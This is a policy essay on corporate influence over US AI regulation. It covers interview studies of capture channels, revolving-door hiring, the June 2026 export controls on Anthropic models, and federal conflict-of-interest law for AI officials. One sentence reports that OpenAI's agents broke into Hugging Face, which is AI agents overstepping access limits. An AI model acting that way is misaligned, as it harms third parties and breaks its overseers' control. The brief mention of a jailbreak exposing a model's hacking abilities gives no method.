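People who agree that companies have too much influence can want opposite policies. AI Now wants binding rules that companies do not write. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate may make capture more likely, because they will seek expertise from dominant companies that have their own interests.

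### The channels that experts named

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies influence the government. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had nothing to do with and good laws that they lobbied for.

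Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND, held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy specialists in the European Union and Britain. The interviewees stayed anonymous, and Wei did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. He showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two of his colleagues then independently sorted the answers into categories.

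| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steer research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about AI systems, or publish only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
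| Media capture | Pay for content, co-host events, build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money or prestigious speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay bodies that write technical standards | 1 |

The most common answer was agenda-setting, which happens before anyone drafts a bill. According to interviewees, executives tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which lawmakers may use as the starting point for legislation. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military: "it feels like you're just losing."

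AI companies make such arguments harder to check by limiting what they disclose. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and several companies have kept their training data private. A government that cannot see the data has to rely on the company's description.

Some critics of the industry also have ties to AI companies. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of these critics at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. Anyone who distrusts Horizon's fellows because of who paid them would have to distrust many of these researchers too.

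Still, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Most feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which is what David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. One, an economist, said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter in a business with "billion-dollar training runs".

These are informed opinions, but the interviewees included people whom the researchers already knew of or heard about through referrals, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how many decisions it changed. Agenda-setting could lead the list because it is easy to notice or because the term is so broad.

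The study also covered only industry, so it cannot show that companies matter more than foundations or advocacy groups. The congressional staffer did say that industry lobbies far more than anyone else. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other interests can influence policy in their own ways, citing an early version of Ahmed's work on the AI safety community as an example. RAND, which funded the study, is one of those interests. It had taken grants from Coefficient Giving and helped draft President Biden's AI order months before the interviews.

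Two later studies used written records instead of interviews. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international summits, and found 249 cases that fit a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common, which is consistent with the emphasis on agenda-setting. But most of this material is not about the United States, and a count based on news articles partly reflects what interests journalists.

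Written comments to agencies look like a weaker channel of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of equal length. This fits with Wei's interviews, in which information overload was mentioned only once.

### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

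AI companies can also use their safety work to argue against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) develop this idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how programmers designed file-sharing software to avoid copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it. An AI company might avoid privacy law by training on synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones) and arguing that the law covers only data about identifiable people. It might change a law by using a technical safeguard to persuade legislators to choose a milder rule.

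Their main example of the second strategy is testing models for dangerous abilities. The extra precautions that companies promise in their safety frameworks depend on these tests, which the companies describe as rigorous. But when a legislature considers binding rules, the same companies stress how immature the tests are. OpenAI called them "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for public comment. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to parts of a California bill on the same grounds, calling the tests' immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

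Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to a fund that supports independent research to improve the tests. According to Yew and Judge, this research makes voluntary testing look more scientific, while binding rules are put off until the science matures.

The two company positions are compatible, because a test can be good enough to make a developer cautious and still too crude to justify a fine. Yew and Judge themselves say that the techniques may protect people, and they ask what else the techniques accomplish. Nor are they hostile to safety research, since both have posts at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on safety and has received funding from Coefficient Giving.

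People who hold this view are less successful at showing that the companies have affected law. Their best example is from Europe, where Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. But many noncommercial developers also wanted the exemption. They do not identify a US legislator who gave up a binding rule because voluntary tests seemed sufficient.

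### Company-funded fellows and officials from the industry

Companies pay for some congressional fellows, as foundations do. In late 2023, Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were among the technology companies funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress. The money went through a respected nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, much as donors' money goes through Horizon.

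Google and Microsoft have a more direct stake in AI law than Coefficient Giving, however, because they would have to obey it. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no budget unless a third party provides one, so companies can "fill the gap". Another interviewee thought companies may simply want laws that work, because badly designed ones are bad for business.

A company could also benefit without giving a fellow any instructions. The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, a company gains from placing an honest engineer in a congressional office, much as a foundation worried about catastrophe gains from placing an engineer who shares that worry. As with Horizon's fellows, there is no documented case of a company-funded fellow changing a bill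 to suit a donor.

In the executive branch, people from the industry have held much more senior posts. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as key architects of President Trump's AI agenda. Both came from technology investing, Krishnan as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposes much AI regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Their financial interests raise separate legal questions, but even without those interests, the president would have heard regularly from people with experience in the industry.

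By June 2026, Sacks had stepped back and Krishnan was about to leave, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, including the push to override state AI laws.

Experience at an AI company can also count against someone. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the federal AI testing center. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

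### From government to AI companies

Moves from government to the AI industry are easier to count than moves the other way. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the watchdog group the Revolving Door Project, lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration staff who went on to work in the AI industry. The group tracks them because they could return to power under a future Democratic president. The list includes several people at Anthropic. Joel Meyer, who helped set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, now runs the company's work with federal civilian agencies. Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council.

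The total is less striking than it sounds, because the Revolving Door Project defines the industry broadly. Its list can include people at chipmakers, investment firms, and consultancies with AI clients. The project also doesn't say how many senior officials left government overall, so the share who took AI jobs is unknown. It acknowledges that some had little choice about leaving, because the Trump administration pushed many career officials out.

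Officials who served under Trump have also moved to AI companies. As of June 2026, Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, was about to join OpenAI. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary after months of tension with the defense secretary. He will advise the company on national security and work with officials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Anthropic has added an official from Trump's first term to its board.

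Some of these hires are for security rather than policy. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have recruited from US intelligence to protect themselves against foreign spies.

A former official brings an employer contacts and knowledge of how an agency works. The greater danger may come earlier, while the official is still in office and hoping for a job in industry. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever writes the first AI rules will be "highly sought after" by industry. Others thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem because there were few rules to write.

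The examples also need to be read with care. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer left for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. One of the two was apparently Bill Gates, who had left Microsoft's board three years earlier and whom Schumer might well have invited anyway.

Hiring can even reduce a company's influence. Anthropic irritated the Trump officials who worked on AI when it hired former Biden staff in 2025, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*.

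### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models show how much access can matter. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its more powerful Mythos 5. The company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

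Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that his staff had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to its hacking abilities. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he had taken charge of the response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system.

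Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged Amodei to withdraw the models. Amodei asked for more time and information and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a general withdrawal. Anthropic said that rival models had the same abilities. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), an unsigned account, says that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

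Trump shared the officials' concern, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The controls covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not screen them out in real time, so it cut off all users.

Officials had other motives too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions fears that Chinese users had gained access. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had ignored a new executive order on cybersecurity. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Sacks denied that the decision had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government.

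The federal AI testing center's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Officials acted on evidence from a company and, if the unsigned account is right, from an intelligence agency. They may have had good reason not to be reassured by a clean result from the center, since its tests could have missed the jailbreak that Amazon found. After the takedown, the center's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration.

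Lifting the controls also depended on a few senior officials. White House staff first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company, according to Transformer. On June 26 the department let about 100 American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by then.

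Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized "ad hoc executive actions", and Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI used similar words. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. In their accounts of the decision, Axios and Transformer name officials and business leaders among the people who shaped it, but no advocacy group.

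That supports the view that companies have the best access, but it doesn't show that they get what they want. Jassy's warning started the process, and without it the models would probably have stayed online that week. But he had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading developer's models, and the government acted only against Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions. Anthropic lost, at least for two and a half weeks, although it had outspent OpenAI on lobbying that spring. It is hard to explain how the government forced one of the largest AI companies to withdraw its best products within a day of a phone call if the companies simply control AI policy.

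The government's conduct later that summer fits the view better. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the White House said it was monitoring the situation. The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed the limited response on his ties to the technology industry. In August the largest AI companies met officials to discuss the government's unpublished rules for AI models, and smaller developers objected to the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

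### When companies disagree or ask for regulation

The smaller developers' complaint suggests that AI companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic opposed a proposed ban on state AI regulation while Sacks and his allies were pushing for federal preemption. Companies that give their models away want exemptions that do nothing for companies that sell access. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to it. When companies disagree in public, officials have to choose between them, and outside groups have a better chance of being heard.

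Some companies also ask for regulation. Shortly before his clash with the administration, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself. In 2024 he had warned against legislating too early, and this considerable change weakens the suspicion that Anthropic would always call the science too immature for law.

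OpenAI has concentrated on the states. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar rules adopted by a few large states become a national standard in practice. According to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*, the company has helped to shape transparency laws in California and New York. In September 2026 it hired three more people for state policy, including Jessica Schumer, an economic official in the Obama administration and the daughter of Senator Schumer.

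Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for why AI companies support regulation. A company may sincerely want to protect the public, or it may want to look better than a rival that is in trouble. It may also hope that the law will require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money to comply. One way to tell these motives apart is to consider how much a rule would cost the company. A developer that already publishes a safety framework would spend little to comply with a rule requiring one, but a government power to stop a product launch could cost it billions, so its support for that power is harder to explain as self-interest.

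A company and a safety-oriented group can want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 with the example of Baptists and bootleggers. Both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists less sincere or determine whether the ban was good policy. After June 2026, Anthropic had a commercial reason to want clear rules for blocking a model, because the lack of such rules had just cut it off from its own customers. Safety-oriented groups had wanted these rules for years because they feared catastrophe.

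The motives are more likely to lead to different positions on details. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads the think tank CSET, told Axios that tests before a product launch could easily be rushed because companies are so eager to release. She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company every few months, whether or not the public can use them. This would be much more intrusive than a test before release, because an inspector would see systems that the company has not announced.

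## Conflicts of interest and independence among AI officials

An official who inspected unreleased models inside AI companies, as Toner suggests, would need to understand the technology and have no stake in the result. Few people meet both conditions, because most of those who know the most advanced models well have worked for the companies that build them or for nonprofits whose donors have firm views about AI. Federal ethics law covers money and recent jobs, but much of the public argument about conflicts of interest concerns beliefs and social circles.

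### What the law covers

The main rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars executive-branch officials from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a rule for a whole industry, but not a broad policy that affects many groups. The law also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, any organization where the official is an employee or board member, and any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. An official whose spouse has OpenAI stock options must stay out of a decision about OpenAI. Violations can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they are willful.

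An official with such an interest can sell it or stay out of the matter (recusal). The government can also grant a written waiver if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's integrity. Under a 1983 Justice Department opinion, as summarized by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the person granting a waiver should weigh the size of the interest, the kind of work and how likely the interest is to compromise the official's service. That person may also consider the government's need for the employee, but only with caution.

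A second rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, concerns impartiality. For a year after leaving an employer, officials should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question their fairness. Their agency can make an exception if its need for them outweighs that concern. The rule applies to contracts, grants and investigations, and probably to the federal AI testing center's agreements with developers, but not to general rules for the industry. A researcher who left Google without shares could help write testing guidance for all developers from the first day in government, but would need permission to test a Google model within a year of leaving the company.

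A third law, 18 U.S.C. 209, bars regular federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, but it exempts some of the most influential people in AI policy.

| Type of worker | Financial-interest law | One-year rule on former employers | Outside pay for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular agency employee | Applies | Applies | Forbidden |
| Special government employee | Applies | Applies | Allowed |
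| Nonprofit employee on loan to an agency | Applies | Applies | Allowed from the home employer |
| Congressional staff member | Does not apply | Does not apply | Forbidden by the chambers' own rules |
| Fellow in a congressional office | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allowed from the sponsor |

Section 208 covers the financial interests of an organization that lends an employee to the government, but not those of the organization's donors. A RAND researcher on loan to NIST could not work on a NIST grant to RAND. But if a nonprofit pays a fellow with money from a billionaire who owns AI shares, those shares do not create a legal conflict of interest for the fellow.

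Congress enforces its own, separate ethics rules. Members must disclose their investments, but they can usually vote on bills that affect an industry they own shares in. House guidance forbids offices from giving fellows duties that benefit the sponsoring organization, apart from what the fellows learn. A Senate office must tell the ethics committee who pays a fellow and how much. For most AI fellows, the sponsor is Horizon, TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so these rules do not cover the sponsors' funders, such as Dustin Moskovitz, Google and Microsoft.

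### Beliefs and memberships

The impartiality rule does not require officials to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views, such as a belief in effective altruism. Donating to an organization or paying its dues does not create a conflict either, though helping to run it can. An official who still sat on the board of an effective altruist charity, for example, would have to stay out of decisions about grants to it.

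There are good reasons to treat officials' beliefs differently from their financial interests. Presidents choose officials partly for their views, and a rule against strong opinions would have excluded the advisers Lina Khan brought in from AI Now, as well as anyone who worried about human extinction. Officials can also resolve a financial conflict by selling their shares, and no similar remedy exists for beliefs.

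Critics think officials' beliefs matter because a testing office has to decide what to test. Staff who expect a catastrophe might spend a small budget on tests for biological weapons risks and nothing on tests for discrimination in hiring, even if they gain nothing financially. Officials may also hope for a later job or grant from people they know, and section 208 applies only once they start negotiating. Financial disclosures would not reveal either problem. Outsiders would need the office to publish its work so they could check which tests it chose, how it ran them and whether its staff listened to people who disagreed.

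### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new testing center. Its two anonymous sources said employees feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the center's objectivity. One said managers had rushed the hire without telling anyone. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, reportedly made the choice herself.

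The Commerce Department confirmed the appointment in April, in an announcement that mentioned no objections. VentureBeat reported threats to resign but did not say how many people had made them, so its report is reasonable evidence of anger inside NIST but not of a mass departure.

Christiano's job was to design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that could endanger national security. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work President Biden's order had asked for on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Kaushik also sympathized with the NIST scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive out the agency's best people.

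The public objection concerned Christiano's beliefs, but he also had a tie to Anthropic. Until April 2024 he was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, and Anthropic said he stepped down to take the government post. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so section 208 probably did not apply. It is less clear whether the impartiality rule did. The center signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 and published results for one of the company's models that November, both within a year of Christiano's departure from the trust, so a reasonable person could have asked whether he should work on either.

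The Commerce Department's announcement describes his career in detail, including his work at OpenAI and the nonprofit he founded, but it omits the trust and doesn't describe his finances or identify the matters he would avoid. He may have recused himself or received permission, and either would have satisfied the rule. The department could have disclosed whether he had done so in one sentence of the announcement.

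Neither step would have settled the critics' concern about the center's priorities. Christiano was one of seven leaders, which helps the department's case on that point. The others included Mark Latonero, who had worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and Elham Tabassi, who was already at NIST.

### Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the job of running the center within days of getting it, and accounts of how this happened differ. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. The Washington Post, as quoted by MeriTalk, reported that Burns was already the director and had to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile listed him as working there since December 2024,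 so officials could easily have found this out before they chose him.

Burns had a real conflict of interest. AI companies usually pay researchers partly in shares, and if he owned any in Anthropic, he would have had to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of everything that affected the company's value, including industry-wide standards. Even without shares, he would for a year have needed permission to oversee tests of Anthropic's models. That would have been a serious limitation for the head of an office that tests those models, though a deputy could have made the decisions about Anthropic. His earlier job at OpenAI mattered less because it had ended at least 16 months before.

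But neither account mentions an ethics violation or a refusal to recuse. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the company a "supply chain risk". If the Post's account is right, the White House was worried about loyalty. Conflict-of-interest rules don't require officials to share the president's dislike of a former employer, only to avoid favoring it.

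The administration did not object to industry experience in general. Kratsios and Krishnan both came from the industry and kept their White House jobs. David Sacks, who held hundreds of technology investments, had served as AI czar until the month before.

### David Sacks's investments

When Trump chose Sacks as AI and crypto czar, *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) noted that the post was apparently part-time, did not need Senate confirmation and would let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He remained there as a general partner.

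Sacks and Craft gave up about $200 million in crypto-related assets, and a White House memo posted in June 2025 said that he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 remaining technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The count does not show what these stakes are worth, and some may be worth little, but a policy that helps the whole industry could raise the value of hundreds of them at once.

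The White House issued waivers that let Sacks work on the crypto and AI industries. The first, from March 5, 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever, and a later one covered AI. "General applicability" means decisions about an industry as a whole, so the crypto waiver did not let him work on a contract for a single company he partly owned.

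Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Under section 208, however, the official responsible for the appointment decides whether to grant a waiver, normally after consulting the ethics office. Trump had fired that office's director a month before the first waiver.

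Sacks's policies generally favored the industry. The Times reported that he had pushed to remove obstacles for AI companies, which could bring Nvidia and others up to $200 billion in new sales. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, an idea that had stalled when Sacks first promoted it. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks also held an AI summit featuring Trump, which his own media company co-hosted.

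None of this proves that Sacks acted for profit. A person who believes that AI needs little regulation might well invest in AI companies and also recommend light rules, just as a donor who fears catastrophe may fund people who share that fear. Because motives are hard to prove, section 208 bars officials in advance from decisions that affect their financial interests. A waiver removes that protection. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, opposed Sacks's policies but cared less about the investments, saying that "my bigger problem is his judgment."

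Another dispute was whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit for special government employees. On September 17, the 167th business day of the administration, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven colleagues sent him a letter asking how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. If he split them evenly, he would have spent about 84 business days in Washington, but any day on which he did more than trivial government work from California would also count. The White House had not published a total. The limit mattered because special status let Sacks keep earning money from Craft while he served.

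His term ended in March 2026, and he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Members of such councils usually serve as special government employees too, so section 208 still applies to their official work, but not to a private conversation with the president. Waivers are easier to get for advisers whose help the government needs.

That gap mattered in May, when Sacks persuaded Trump to delay signing an executive order on AI. He warned that its voluntary government testing could become compulsory in practice. Weeks later, Trump signed a compromise that gives the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump about the order, so Sacks may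 not have been solely responsible for the shorter period. Still, the evidence that he changed a policy is stronger than the evidence that Christiano or Burns did, and he acted after leaving the post in which the ethics rules restricted him most.

### The testing center without a permanent director

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent almost four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. MITRE runs a cybersecurity research center for NIST under contract, so the impartiality rule could have applied to Fall as well if NIST had to make a decision about that contract. But he had no known ties to an AI developer.

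The center was evaluating many models when he arrived. In May it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. A podcast guest, whose comments appear in the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, said the center was also barred from meetings and could not release even its evaluations of Chinese models. The claim about meetings is secondhand.

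Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that officials gave no reason. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. In April, however, the department had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without saying he would soon leave.

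Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and had joined NIST three weeks earlier. According to the Associated Press, he was still serving as both NIST director and acting head in November.

By then the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October 12 report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former government officials who said that officials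 at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. The two reports may describe different stages of the same change.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration fighting with one developer could instead publicize that company's failures and stay quiet about its rivals'. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

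Supporters of the change think being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to decision-makers. The events of June support this argument, because the center had tested Anthropic's model but its results had little influence on the export restrictions.

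The center has never been legally independent of the president, who appoints the commerce secretary and can fire him. The White House is entitled to supervise it, so a report to Kratsios is not improper in itself. White House supervision is more worrying when the center's assessments are secret, because outside scientists can no longer check its methods or notice if a conclusion does not match the data. Members of Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

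### Expertise and independence

The choices of director in 2026 illustrate the trade-off. Burns had recently worked on advanced models but came from one of the companies he would have had to test. Fall and Raman had run large scientific organizations, but neither came from an AI developer, so they would have depended more on their staff for technical judgment. A good manager can do that, but the center then has to find the same scarce specialists to work as staff.

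Each place a regulator could look for AI experts has a drawback. Safety nonprofits employ people who test models, but often take money from donors who want stricter rules. University researchers may depend on companies for funding or computing power. The national laboratories have experts on nuclear and biological weapons who have little reason to favor either side, but they may not know how to get dangerous information out of a model trained to refuse. NIST's own scientists understand measurement well, but some of them doubted in 2024 that the center's subject was ready to be measured.

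Excluding everyone with a past tie would leave too few people to do the work and would not make the rest neutral. The center would do better to hire from several of these groups and have people from different backgrounds check one another's work. A former Anthropic researcher could test OpenAI's models if any earlier job at OpenAI fell outside the one-year period, but might want Anthropic's rival to do badly. A second tester with no ties to either company would reduce that risk. This requires enough staff for two people to know each subject, which is difficult on the center's budget of about $10 million.

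### What the remedies would solve

Disclosing who funds fellows would help a senator see when an adviser and a favorite think tank depend on the same foundation. Senate offices already report who pays a fellow, and Horizon publishes its fellows' names and hosts. Congress could put this information in one public list and add each sponsor's largest donors. The list would have to cover companies that fund fellowships as well as foundations, and donor-advised funds would still hide some individual donors. Disclosure also would not change who gets selected, so an office could know who was paying and still choose from a narrow range of candidates.

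Recusal works best when an official's conflict concerns one company or one grant. Christiano could have left Anthropic's tests to others and still done most of his job. Sacks would have had almost nothing to do if he had recused himself from everything that affected AI companies, so realistically he had to sell his investments or get a waiver. Regular officials who sell assets to comply with ethics rules can defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell at all. Letting special government employees defer the tax would remove one excuse for keeping their shares.

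Congress could also make waivers harder to get by requiring the Office of Government Ethics to approve each one and publish its reasons, instead of leaving the decision to the White House, which wants the adviser. The change would work only if the president could not easily replace the head of the ethics office, as Trump did in 2025. It also would not have stopped Sacks from lobbying the president after leaving his job as AI czar.

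Higher public pay would reduce the need for outside salaries and widen the choice of candidates. Paying 25 specialists $200,000 a year more than they would otherwise earn in government would cost $5 million, which is half of the center's budget but little compared with most federal programs. But a researcher leaving an AI company might still lose more in shares than the government could offer, and a better salary does not remove loyalty to a former employer or the hope of a future job. Kratsios's idea of "tours of duty" makes the problem of future jobs worse, since people who come for two years have to think about their next employer almost at once. Such tours do bring in current knowledge that a permanent staff may lose.

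H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, has support from both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported his withdrawn amendment for a larger budget, according to FedScoop. Permanent status would make it harder for a president to close the center or change its purpose by order, and might reassure specialists considering jobs there.

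Making the center permanent would not by itself protect its findings. NIST has existed under federal law for more than a century, and its director still answers to the commerce secretary. To make the center more independent, Congress would have to add specific duties and limits, such as a deadline for publishing each assessment, with an exception for details that could help an attacker, and a rule that only the scientists who ran a test may change its conclusions. It could also require the center to tell Congress when anyone outside the office asks for a change. Officials could still delay a report or choose a compliant director, but withholding a report entirely would break the law.

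## Whether outside staff, testimony and comments change policy

Ethics and disclosure rules matter most if outside advisers can change what the government does. The offices most likely to invite an adviser are those that already want the policy the adviser supports. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show influence, although people who believe advisers change policy usually cite cases in which an office or agency adopted a policy that a fellow, a witness or an advocacy group had wanted.

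### Why agreement proves little

Suppose that 20 of the 100 Senate offices care a lot about AI and each introduce three AI bills a year, while the other 80 each introduce one every two years. Fifteen of the offices that care each take on a fellow, whose work doesn't affect how many bills the office introduces. That year, the offices with fellows introduce three AI bills each and the rest average about 0.65. Anyone who compared the two groups would wrongly credit each fellow with more than two bills.

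Real placements have the same problem. An office asks for an AI fellow because it plans to work on AI, and a fellow with several offers can pick the office with the most promising plans. If the senator and the fellow agree a year later, they may have agreed from the start.

Comparing an office with its own past doesn't help much in measuring a fellow's effect. Interest in AI rose throughout Congress after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so an office that took a fellow in 2023 would probably have done more on AI that year even without one.

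Influence can also go unrecorded. If a fellow talks a senator out of an unworkable amendment, the public record contains nothing about it. So the shortage of documented cases doesn't show that fellows lack influence. RAND's part in President Biden's AI order might have stayed unknown without the recording that Politico obtained.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Political scientists long explained lobbying as a way to buy legislators' votes with donations or favors, or to change their minds with information, but neither explanation accounts very well for this pattern.

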